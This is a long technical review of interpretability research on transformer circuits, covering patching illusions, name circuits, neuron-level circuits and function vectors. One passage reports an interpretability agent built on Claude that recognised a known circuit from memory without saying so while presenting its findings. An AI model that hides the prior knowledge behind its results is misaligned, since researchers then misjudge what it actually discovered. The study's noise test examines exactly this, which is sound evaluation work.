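The search worked well in the residual stream after layer 8, at the final position. Patching one direction there from a sentence with the names in the opposite order reduced the logit difference by 140.7% on average, enough to reverse the preference. The model chose the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. The direction was also similar to the one that most affects the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. This result from a newer method supports Wang and colleagues' claim about the position signal.

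The same search produced a stranger result in layer 8's feed-forward layer. Replacing all of the layer's activations strengthened the preference for the right name by 8%, but patching just one trained direction among those activations reduced the logit difference by 46.7%.

Makelov and colleagues explain this with a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three hidden units have values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first also varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output if it weren't always zero.

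Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run where the input was 5. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) in the first run and (5, 0, 5) in the second, but the researcher patches only along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit. The patch has turned variation in the unused first unit into activity in the second, which is never active when the network runs normally.

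In each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the layer's output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their trained direction that lay in those unused dimensions, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They could also find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices. They call the result an interpretability illusion because the patch changes the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

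Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that genuine representations will often overlap with directions that later parts of a network ignore, so the test for illusions can reject good explanations. In the tiny network, they take the third unit, which plainly carries the signal, and remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output. Patching along the remaining part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

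That calculation uses the leftover vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' test patches the whole line along which the vector points, which means scaling it back to length one, and the output is then 5. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, because the tiny network's output depends on only one direction and both leftovers point along it. Neither version of the test can therefore tell the two directions apart in this example. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their labels are artificial, since a different choice of coordinates would swap the directions' roles.

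Wu and colleagues point out that patching the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 small changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they see this as a failure to find any structure. They also note, correctly, that a percentage change in logit difference can exaggerate an effect, because halving a tiny preference makes no practical difference. But the original logit difference here was about 3.5, so cutting it by 46.7% would take the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 33 to 1 down to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues reasonably count that as a large effect for one component, even though it rarely changes the answer.

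Although their titles suggest more disagreement, neither group thinks that this feed-forward layer normally supplies the position signal. A successful patch along a trained direction isn't enough to show that a component performs a particular function. Researchers should also check what happens when they patch the whole component, and when they remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the component's output.

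Wu and colleagues also used the search to test how many heads carry the position signal. Leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10 did the most harm, which fits the original circuit. But the signal from either head alone never changed the answer, and the two together changed it in less than 20% of cases, compared with about 48% for the layer's whole attention output. They conclude that the information is spread across all the heads in the layer. Their measure may overstate how widely it is spread, because it doesn't count cases where a head weakens the preference without reversing it. Still, the result suggests that the S-inhibition class is less clearly defined than the list of four heads implies.

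### New studies of an old circuit

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined the cases where GPT-2 small gets the task wrong. The model was right on 79.7% of their 300 prompts, compared with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported, but the two studies defined a correct answer differently. Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as correct if the right name had a higher logit than the repeated one. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted it as correct only if the right name was the first word the model produced. If the model continues with "the" or "his", it fails the second test but can still pass the first. The right name's average probability of 49% in the original study suggests that this could happen fairly often. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their accuracy as within the range of the earlier work, but the two percentages aren't comparable.

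The prompts used eight objects, and 42 of the 61 failures came from the 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of those prompts and on 7.5% of the others. In five versions of the experiment with different random prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93.3%. The study doesn't list the wrong answers, so it isn't clear whether the model chose the wrong name or no name at all. It is plausible that the model predicted "the" instead of a name, since "the keys to the" is a common phrase. If so, these failures have little to do with the circuit, which only concerns the choice between two names.

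Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also looked for the cause of the failures with a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream at layer 8. The feature most strongly associated with failure was 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. Its automatically generated label was about cryptographic keys, which suggested an appealing explanation that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names.

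The explanation failed when they tested it. Removing the feature from the residual stream should have improved accuracy on the "keys" prompts, but accuracy fell slightly, from 6.7% to 4.4%. In the other four versions of the experiment, a different feature had the strongest association with failure. The feature was a good indicator that the prompt contained "keys", and its label made this correlation look like an explanation. Several features acting together, or something in an earlier layer, could still be responsible.

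Researchers also use the circuit to test AI systems that do interpretability research. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. They gave it the heads in a published circuit and asked it to work out what each one does, using the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. Another language model then compared its descriptions with those in the original papers. Across six circuits, the agent did fairly well, though it rarely matched the human explanations completely.

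For the name circuit, a good match may be weak evidence that the agent discovered anything. When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the circuit, without any experiments, it listed the classes, many of the individual heads and their roles. The list had errors, such as two extra duplicate-token heads, but it plainly came from published work. The agent never mentioned during the experiments that it recognised the task, so a researcher who hadn't asked what it already knew could easily have credited it with a discovery.

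To test how much the system relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into the experimental results. If the system had relied only on memory, the noise shouldn't have affected its performance. Performance hardly changed at first but dropped substantially once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture. Memory alone therefore can't explain the system's performance, although it may have helped when the results were moderately noisy.

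The same study also tests Wang and colleagues' classes without relying on anyone's descriptions of the heads. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. Haklay and colleagues exchanged the QK and OV circuits of each pair of heads separately and measured how much the predictions changed. They then scored how well different groupings kept interchangeable heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published classes scored 0.21, and random groups averaged −0.28. Name movers, for example, were more interchangeable with one another than with heads from other classes. The classes are far from cleanly separated, but the result supports the original grouping with an intervention that Wang and colleagues never used.

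## How do attention heads and neurons combine to produce an answer?

GPT-2 small can pick "Mary" using attention heads that copy, because the name is already in the sentence. Often the right next word hasn't appeared yet, so no head can copy it. For example, a model should predict "only" after "for reference purposes", even if "only" isn't in the earlier text. The model has to recognise the phrase and then supply a word that fits, and different components can handle these two steps.

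### Heads that activate word-predicting neurons

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, looked for pairs in which an attention head recognises a context and a later neuron supplies the next word. They started with the neurons, whose output is easier to read. For each neuron in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), they took the dot product of its value vector with every token's vector and used the highest result as the neuron's score. They called the 40 top-scoring neurons in each layer next-token neurons, because each strongly promotes one particular token.

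The researchers ran 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text and code, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They then worked out which heads had activated it. Because the residual stream is a sum, each earlier head contributes its own share to the input of a neuron with input weights *k*:

head's contribution to the neuron = head output · *k*

This is the same calculation as direct logit attribution, with the neuron's input weights in place of a token's unembedding vector. It can therefore identify a head that does not directly promote any word but activates the neuron for "only". The formula is approximate because it leaves out the normalisation before the feed-forward layer. Neo and colleagues called a head active on a passage if its contribution was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

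Some heads help activate a neuron in only some of the passages where it is active. One head helps activate the neuron for "as" in "will be available as early as" and "would reach as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". The neuron for "number" has one head for rankings ("peaked at number one") and another for identification ("passport number"). The heads show which kind of phrase leads the model to use the neuron. The neuron's word list can't show this because it is the same in all these passages.

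To test such patterns at scale, the researchers showed GPT-4 passages in which a head was active and passages in which it was inactive, and asked it to explain the difference. GPT-4's explanation was that the "as" head is active for phrases that indicate an approximate time, a range or a comparison. But the published examples that activate this head all contain an earlier "as", and the others don't, so a head that simply detects that word would fit the examples equally well.

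GPT-4 then had to predict from its explanation alone whether the head would be active in ten new passages. The researchers scored the predictions like this:

head explanation score = ½ × (share of "active" predictions that were right + share of "inactive" predictions that were right)

They call these two shares the true positive and true negative rates, but those terms normally mean the share of active passages, and the share of inactive ones, that GPT-4 identified correctly. With the formula they used, predictions unrelated to the head's activity would score about 0.5 on average. The mean in GPT-2 Large was 0.575 when GPT-4's explanation was based on 20 passages, and slightly lower with 10 or 30, so the average explanation was only a little better than guessing. Individual scores are also unreliable because each is based on ten passages. If GPT-4 predicted "active" every time for a head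 that was active in seven of the ten, it would score 0.7 without distinguishing active passages from inactive ones.

As a baseline, the researchers repeated the procedure with 20 random neurons from each of the last five layers. Next-token neurons tended to score towards the high end of the range, and random neurons towards the low end. Mean scores for next-token neurons were also higher than the random baseline in two smaller GPT-2 models and two Pythia models.

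Some low scores probably reflect GPT-4's limits as an interpreter. It struggled to explain heads that, like induction heads, were active when a passage repeated an earlier phrase. Each passage repeated a different phrase, so GPT-4 found no shared wording and gave vague explanations, such as that the text had "a more complex context".

To test for a causal effect, Neo and colleagues set individual heads to zero and measured the probability of the neuron's token. The probability fell more on passages where the head was active than on those where it was inactive, and the difference was statistically significant in all three GPT-2 models. The drops were small compared with the original probabilities, possibly because other heads respond to the same phrases or because backup heads take over, as they do in the name circuit. The experiment also doesn't show that the heads act through the neuron,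 since a head could raise the probability of "only" directly and removing it would produce the same result. Path patching with the neuron's input as the receiver would separate these possibilities.

### When memory and the prompt disagree

Sometimes a prompt contains an answer that conflicts with what the model learned in training. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested this by giving models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asking for the capital of Poland. The model could repeat "London" (the in-context answer) or recall "Warsaw" (the memorised answer). The 62,992 prompts paired 248 countries with wrong capitals.

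A model's answer depended partly on its training data. Models recalled the true capital more often for countries that appear frequently in the Pile, and they were less likely to repeat a false capital if it was a frequently mentioned city. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, also relied more on memory.

Yu and colleagues looked for heads that influence the choice by projecting the output of each of the 384 heads in Pythia 1.4B onto the two cities and subtracting one logit from the other. They used 100 prompts on which the model had given the in-context answer and 100 on which it had given the memorised one. Some heads consistently favoured one side. They chose a memory head, 15.7, and an in-context head, and multiplied each head's output by a constant. A constant of 1 leaves the output unchanged, 0 removes it, and a negative number reverses its direction.

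Reversing the memory head had by far the largest effect. Across all the prompts, the share of in-context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% (88% in the paper's abstract), and the share of memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. The answers also no longer depended on how often the country and city appear in the training data. Strengthening the same head raised memorised answers only to 50%. Strengthening the in-context head increased in-context answers by 12%, but had little effect when the false capital was a well-known city.

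The model's sentences suggest a more complicated explanation for these numbers than the memory head switching between two sources of knowledge. Before the intervention, about 13% of the model's answers began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is". Afterwards, 91% did, and 92% of those named the in-context city, so the model was largely copying the false sentence from the prompt. Originally, about 31% of answers named neither city, often because the model just repeated the country's name. This share fell to about 10%, so roughly a third of the rise in in-context answers reflects fewer failed answers rather than the in-context city replacing the true capital.

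A negative constant is also a stronger intervention than ablation, because the reversed head suppresses "Warsaw" instead of merely no longer promoting it. The head would never do this in that situation without the intervention. The result shows that the head's output can control the answer, but not how much the unmodified model relies on this head rather than others that recall the same fact.

Yu and colleagues then used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into ranked directions, to find the directions in which the OV weights of head 15.7 write most strongly. They projected each direction onto the vocabulary to get a list of words. Many of the lists contained place names and related words, such as "Italy", "Naples" and "Giovanni", or "Japan", "Singapore" and "Tokyo". For comparison, they did the same for head 19.4, whose lists had no clear theme. They call 19.4 the in-context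 head, but elsewhere in the paper they number that head 19.14 or 19.12, so it isn't certain that they analysed the head they had scaled.

The geographical lists suggested that the head was less general than the name "memory head" implies, and results on a second dataset, CounterFact, supported this. CounterFact covers many kinds of fact, including who developed a product. When the researchers applied the same scaling there without adjusting it, in-context and memorised answers both became less common, and the model gave more invalid answers. However, the readability of a head's weights isn't a reliable guide to its importance. Another head, 11.11, had a similar effect on capitals, although its word lists were much harder to interpret.

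### Choosing the units of a circuit

Strengthening attention heads did little to bring out memorised answers. Yu and colleagues suggest this may be because feed-forward layers store much of what a model knows. If so, a circuit for recalling facts would need to include neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built circuits from individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters.

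Many researchers had avoided building circuits from neurons because these circuits seemed to be much larger than those built from sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues argue that this was partly because earlier comparisons had treated each coordinate of a feed-forward layer's output as a neuron, instead of using the activations inside the layer.

The difference matters because a neuron writes to many coordinates of the layer's output at once, and in a real model the output has thousands. Suppose the output has three coordinates, and a neuron has the value vector (2, −1, 3) and an activation of 2. The neuron adds 4, −2 and 6 to the three coordinates. To keep this contribution, a circuit made of activations needs one unit, while a circuit made of output coordinates needs three, each of which also contains contributions from other neurons.

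We also have reason to expect individual activations to be meaningful, because the layer's nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so training can give each its own role. The output's coordinates are not special in this way, since a rotated set of coordinates would describe the same vector equally well.

Arora and colleagues compared the units on four sets of sentences that test subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers like", it should prefer "does" to "do". Each sentence had a partner whose subject differed in number. The researchers used 300 pairs from each set to choose the units and another 40 to test the circuit. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output coordinates.

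### Scoring neurons in one backward pass

To choose the units, the researchers estimated how much each neuron affects the logit difference between the two verbs. Switching off hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take far too long, so they used gradients, which measure how much the result would change for a small change in each activation. A backward pass, the calculation that training relies on, works back through the model from the output and computes the gradients for all the neurons at once.

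A gradient can mislead when the change isn't small. A common remedy, integrated gradients, moves the activations step by step from their values on one sentence to their values on its partner and averages the gradients along the way. In this study, that took ten backward passes. Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method called RelP, which another group developed at the same time and which needs only one:

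neuron's score = (activation on the original sentence − activation on its partner) × gradient in a simplified model

The simplified model gives exactly the same output as the real one on the original sentence, but its backward pass holds constant the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights of every head, and the multiplier that the nonlinear function applies in each neuron. The remaining operations are almost all addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so the gradient no longer depends on the size of the change.

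One multiplication is left over. In Llama, each neuron multiplies two projections of the residual stream. If the frozen multiplier is *s* and the projections are *g* and *u*, the activation is *sgu*. Multiplying each projection by its gradient and adding the results gives

*g* × (*su*) + *u* × (*sg*) = 2*sgu*

which is double the correct total. With *s* = 0.5, *g* = 3 and *u* = 4, the activation is 6 but the contributions add up to 12. The method therefore halves the gradient at this step. Without this correction, every route through a neuron would count twice, and a route through several neurons would be exaggerated even more.

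Because the method freezes the other parts, it doesn't count a neuron's effect on where later heads attend, or its effect on the model's confidence through a normalisation divisor, which is how entropy neurons work. To reduce the risk of being misled by these omissions, Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to choose neurons. They tested the resulting circuits in the original model, where attention and normalisation respond to every change.

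To test a circuit, the researchers replaced the activation of each neuron outside it with that neuron's average. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the logit difference when every neuron is replaced this way and 1 is the logit difference of the intact model. They measured completeness on the same scale, but replaced the neurons inside the circuit instead, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

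With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, and the earlier gap between neurons and sparse-autoencoder features disappeared. This count treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two. The main pattern also held in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Activations still did better than output coordinates when the researchers chose neurons without using the partner sentences, which matters because real text doesn't come in pairs.

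The circuit is more complex than its size suggests. It includes only neurons, so the attention heads that carry information from the subject to the verb keep working outside it. The name circuit left out the neurons instead, and its 26 heads worked alongside every neuron in the model. The subject-verb circuit also has many connections. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to recover just over 80% of the logit difference.

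RelP isn't clearly better than an existing gradient method at finding circuits made of heads and whole layers. On a public benchmark for this task, both had an average error of 0.08 in Llama 3.1, compared with 0.74 for random choices. The evidence for RelP comes mainly from its results with individual neurons.

The researchers found neurons with recognisable roles in one of the grammar circuits. At the subject's position, for example, a neuron in layer 17 responded to plural nouns in several languages. Just before the verb, a neuron in layer 29 was active ahead of forms of "be". These roles suggest a plausible path from the noun's number to the verb's form, but the researchers identified them from text that activated the neurons, not by intervening on the neurons.

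### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then traced how a model answers a question with a hidden step, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model could first identify the state as Texas and then get Austin from Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The answer alone wouldn't distinguish these explanations.

They used the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta trained to follow instructions, and measured each neuron's contribution to the sum of the five highest logits. For this question, 257 neurons contributed at least 0.5% of the total. The researchers excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and didn't seem specific to any of them.

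To interpret the rest, they used neuron descriptions from Choi and colleagues (2024), who had a language model write 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron from text that activated it. Choi and colleagues kept the candidate from which another model could best predict the neuron's activity. Activations in Llama can be negative, so each neuron has one description for each sign. These descriptions cover when a neuron is active, not which words it promotes.

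The researchers picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | states in general; statehood |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | capitals in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
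| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | phrases about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | words ending in "un" |

The order of the layers roughly fits the proposed reasoning, with neurons labelled "Dallas" appearing early and those labelled "Austin" at the end. However, some labels fit the neurons only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and nobody would guess "Austin" from a description about words ending in "un". The labels reflect both what the neurons respond to and what the researchers expected to find.

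Arora and colleagues tested each group by multiplying the activations of all its neurons by a constant between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. This is good evidence for the hidden step, because if the model had only associated Dallas with Austin, suppressing the Texas neurons shouldn't have produced another state's capital. Scaling four of the other groups also changed the top answer in the expected way.

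Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer. The words "capital" and "Dallas" may be enough for the model to interpret the question, or other neurons may carry the same information. Neurons can therefore have descriptions that fit the question even when steering them doesn't change the answer.

The experiment used whichever constant worked best for each group, and large negative constants push neurons well outside their normal range. As with the reversed memory head, the model may be responding to an unusual signal rather than to the absence of a normal one. Steering random groups of the same size would show how easily any disturbance changes the answer, though random changes probably wouldn't replace one state's capital with another's so neatly.

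A test of one neuron avoids part of this problem. A neuron in layer 23, described as responding to "is" in phrases about state capitals, had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. The researchers scaled its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions about different cities. In most of the questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron seems to help convert a state into its capital, and when its output is too low, the model often answers with the state.

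### Neurons compared with learned features

Arora and colleagues modelled this experiment on Lindsey and colleagues (2025), whose *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced the same kind of question using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. Arora and colleagues report that their six groups match the categories in that study, even though they used a different model and its original neurons. *The Residual Stream*, published by Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the internal features of models, gives a similar result for groups of learned features. Suppressing the "capital" step there also makes the model answer "Texas".

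It is encouraging that two methods with different weaknesses found similar steps, but the researchers knew the earlier categories when they chose and grouped their neurons. They grouped only 23 of the 257 neurons (about 9%), and their explanation leaves out the other 234 despite their measurable contributions. *ADAG* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, automates the grouping and describes whole groups, which leaves less room for this kind of selection.

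Neurons need no extra training and, unlike learned features, reproduce their layer's output exactly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) raises a further concern that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect researchers' choice of units instead of the model's own mechanism. This concern applies less to neurons, because the model computes with them, but it still applies to the groups and labels that people add afterwards.

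Other tasks gave mixed results. For addition problems with numbers up to 99, Arora and colleagues found neurons that contributed only when the answer ended in a particular digit, which matches earlier results with learned features. They identified these neurons by labelling 10,000 problems with the last digit of the answer and measuring how well each neuron's score separated one digit from the rest. But the automatic descriptions usually didn't mention this role. One neuron for answers ending in 7 was described as responding to years in texts on American presidents, and the only clue to its role was that the example years ended in 7. For questions about opposites in nine languages, they found neurons for the language, the word and the quality the word describes (such as temperature), but no single neuron for the relation "opposite of".

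The evidence that neurons match learned features is more direct for sparse autoencoders than for cross-layer transcoders. The grammar experiment compared neurons and sparse autoencoders quantitatively on the same model. The comparison with cross-layer transcoders relies on similar-looking steps in different models, so it doesn't show which method would give the smaller or more accurate circuit for the Dallas question.

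### How far the explanations reach

All of these studies find a step between the prompt and the answer that people can put into words, such as a type of phrase or the state of Texas, and then change the answer by intervening on that step. The size of the effect depends heavily on how strong the intervention is. When Neo and colleagues removed one head, the probability of the word barely changed. Yu and colleagues changed most answers with one head, but they had to reverse its output. The capital neuron in layer 23 is the most convincing single component, because scaling it by ordinary amounts changed most answers.

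The prompts are also narrow. Neo and colleagues studied only neurons that promote whole words, and only when those neurons were most active, in passages of up to 100 tokens. Arora and colleagues used 50 questions with nearly identical wording. Only Yu and colleagues applied an intervention unchanged to a much broader set of facts, and it stopped working there.

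## What do attention heads carry when a model infers a task from examples?

A model that continues "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:" with "slow" has to work out the task as well as the answer. It predicts the answer at the last token, so attention heads must carry information about the task from the examples to that token. If a few heads carry most of this information, their combined output should represent the task, and adding that output to the model's activations on a prompt without examples should make the model do the same task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li et al., 2023) tested this prediction on more than 40 tasks.

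### Ranking heads by what they restore

Todd and colleagues worked mostly with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads (28 layers of 16). As a rough first test, they averaged the whole residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added the average at layer 12 while the model processed a new word with no examples. GPT-J gave the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. The stream therefore held some information about the task, and the researchers looked for the heads that had put it there.

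They first gave the model 100 prompts for a task, each with ten correct examples and a new word (the query). For each head *h* and task *t*, they averaged the head's output *a* at the last token:

*ā*(*h*, *t*) = sum over the prompts *p* of *a*(*h*, *p*) ÷ number of prompts

They then shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold". These prompts no longer demonstrate a rule. The researchers replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much this helped:

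effect of *h* = P(right answer, with the output of *h* set to *ā*(*h*, *t*)) − P(right answer)

For example, if GPT-J gives "slow" a probability of 0.10 on a shuffled prompt and 0.14 after the replacement, the head's effect is 0.04. The researchers averaged these effects over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks and ranked the heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of the top ten heads' average outputs:

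*v*(*t*) = sum over the top ten heads of *ā*(*h*, *t*)

The ranking combines all the tasks, so the same ten heads supply every function vector, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. Todd and colleagues chose ten because adding more heads made little difference for most tasks. They used more for larger models, up to 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B.

Most of the ten heads are in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend mainly to the examples' answers, such as "cold" and "short". Induction heads attend in a similar way, but some of the ten don't behave like induction heads on other repeated text.

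As in other patching experiments, the ranking does not capture what both kinds of prompt share, which here is the layout and the kind of word that counts as an answer. But the function vector is the sum of the top heads' complete outputs, so it can include information about the layout if those heads carry it.

### Using the vector without the examples

To test a function vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model, and let the later layers run normally. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks (antonyms, capital cities, capitalising words, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals).

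| Model | No examples | Ten examples with shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-J with the average of the whole stream | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-J with the function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 70B with the function vector | 83.8% | 96.5% |

Without a function vector, the models did much better when given shuffled examples than when given none, partly because they can guess some tasks even from wrong answers. GPT-J with the function vector was also far more accurate with shuffled examples than without examples. The vector evidently doesn't replace everything that examples provide. Much of the difference probably comes from the examples showing the layout and the type of answer.

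These scores count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples. A score of 57.5% therefore means that the vector recovers a little over half of what GPT-J can do with examples, not that GPT-J answers 57.5% of all queries correctly. The researchers also ran GPT-J on the unfiltered queries, and its accuracy fell only slightly on a few tasks. When an answer had several tokens, they checked only the first.

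Accuracy varied widely between tasks. In another set of runs without examples, GPT-J's accuracy with the vector ranged from 19.7% for past tenses to 83.2% for capital cities. The vectors for synonyms, sentiment and the sport an athlete plays had little effect. On 34 additional tasks, average accuracy without examples was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

The vectors also helped in prompt layouts other than the one they came from. The researchers extracted them from prompts that marked each pair with "Q:" and "A:", then tested them in 20 other layouts, such as "input:" and "output:". Given no examples, GPT-J averaged 40.0% accuracy with the vector and 6.2% without it.

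They also put words into ordinary sentences, then added the antonym vector at the last token and at each token the model generated. They counted an answer as correct if the word's opposite appeared within five tokens.

| Sentence to continue | GPT-J | With the antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

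The last sentence is the most convincing case because it is a request for a synonym, yet with the vector GPT-J produced an antonym more than half the time. The scoring is generous, since a phrase such as "not slow" would count as a correct antonym of "fast". But GPT-J hardly ever mentioned the opposite without the vector, so the vector clearly changed what it wrote.

The French vector sometimes had a broader effect than its examples required. After "The word 'link' can be understood as a synonym for", the model gave "lien" and then wrote the rest of the sentence in French. The examples had shown only single words, so a label such as "translate this word" is too narrow.

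### Saving the whole residual stream

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result independently without selecting any heads. They propose that in-context learning has two stages. The model compresses the examples *S* into a vector θ, then applies θ to the query *x*:

θ = *A*(*S*), and answer = *f*(*x*, θ)

This is hard to test because a transformer can attend to the examples and the query at every layer. The vector might already contain the answer to the query, and later layers might use information from the examples instead of the vector. Using two separate runs prevented both problems.

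Suppose the task is to name the colour of a fruit or vegetable, and the query is "Corn". The first run uses the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where "Plum" is a dummy query. The researchers save the residual stream at the last arrow after a chosen layer. In the second run, the prompt is only "Corn →". After the same layer, they replace the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector. The saved vector can't contain the answer for "Corn", and the second prompt has no examples. If the model still answers "Yellow", the vector must have carried the task.

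Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers in seven models with up to 30 billion parameters. With a saved vector instead of examples, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with only 10–20% when they had neither. The researchers chose the layer on separate data, and it was always an intermediate one.

In a second experiment, they left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for another. With examples that turned verbs into the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers could still have attended to the examples, so these results are good evidence that the examples have had most of their effect by the layer where the vector is inserted, although three pairs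 is a small sample.

A task vector contains everything at one position, including the outputs of feed-forward layers and traces of the dummy word, so it doesn't show which components carry the task. A function vector identifies particular heads but leaves out whatever the others contribute. The accuracies reported in the two papers aren't comparable because the papers used different tasks and scoring methods.

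Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested both methods on the same tasks in GPT-J and the newer Qwen3-4B. Both kinds of vector worked for antonyms and for finding the negating word in a sentence, with accuracy on the second task reaching about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. They worked much less well for finding the words that a negation applies to, such as "call customer service often" in "I do not call customer service often". Accuracy on this task was between 0% and 50%, even though the researchers counted only sentences the model got right with ten examples. The researchers suggest that tasks with multi-word answers may be hard to capture in a vector, or that the models never grasped this concept well from the examples.

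### Why function vectors fail in late layers

In most of Todd and colleagues' experiments, function vectors worked best when added at early and middle layers and had almost no effect at the last ones. Their effect must therefore be mostly indirect. Later heads and neurons carry out the task in response to the vector, and too few of them remain if it is added near the end. If the vector worked by directly raising the logits of suitable answers, the layer would hardly matter, because the residual stream would carry the vector to the output from any layer.

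Antonyms provide a separate argument. Suppose that adding a fixed vector *d* to a word's vector turned the word into its opposite. Then

big + *d* = small, and small + *d* = big

Substituting the first equation into the second gives big + 2*d* = big, so *d* must be zero. No fixed shift between word vectors can produce antonyms in both directions, but a single function vector can. It triggers the model's search for an opposite, and the model must still find the opposite of the particular word.

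The argument rules out a shift applied to the word's own vector. It doesn't completely rule out adding a fixed vector near the output, where the model may already have the opposite among its candidates. The vectors Todd and colleagues extracted fail in late layers, so they don't work that way, but another vector might.

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained such vectors. They froze the model, added a vector at one layer, and adjusted it by gradient descent until the right answers became as probable as possible. In Llama 3.1 8B, they compared it with the two extracted kinds at layer 16 of 32, averaging over seven tasks:

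| Vector added at layer 16 | Accuracy without examples |
|---|---|
| Function vector | 37.30% |
| Task vector from the whole stream | 37.80% |
| Trained vector | 83.49% |

The trained vector did slightly better than ordinary prompting with eight examples, which scored just under 80%. It also did better than the extracted vectors at all the other layers. Its accuracy declined towards the end of the model but remained useful, so late layers can respond to the right added vector.

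Yang and colleagues studied how these vectors change on the way to the output in a sentiment task with the answers "positive" and "negative". Vectors trained for late layers already pointed towards the answer words. Vectors trained for early layers didn't, but later layers gradually turned them in that direction. A single matrix for each starting layer reproduced most of this effect, so Yang and colleagues describe it as largely linear, whereas Todd and colleagues had concluded that function vectors trigger nonlinear computation.

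The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The fitted matrix adds the same change to the final stream for every review. That can be enough for sentiment, because the model may already represent whether a review is favourable and need only a cue to answer with one of the two labels. Finding the opposite of a word takes more than such a cue. Four of the seven tasks averaged in the overall accuracies were also classification tasks, so the averages don't show how well a late vector works for antonyms.

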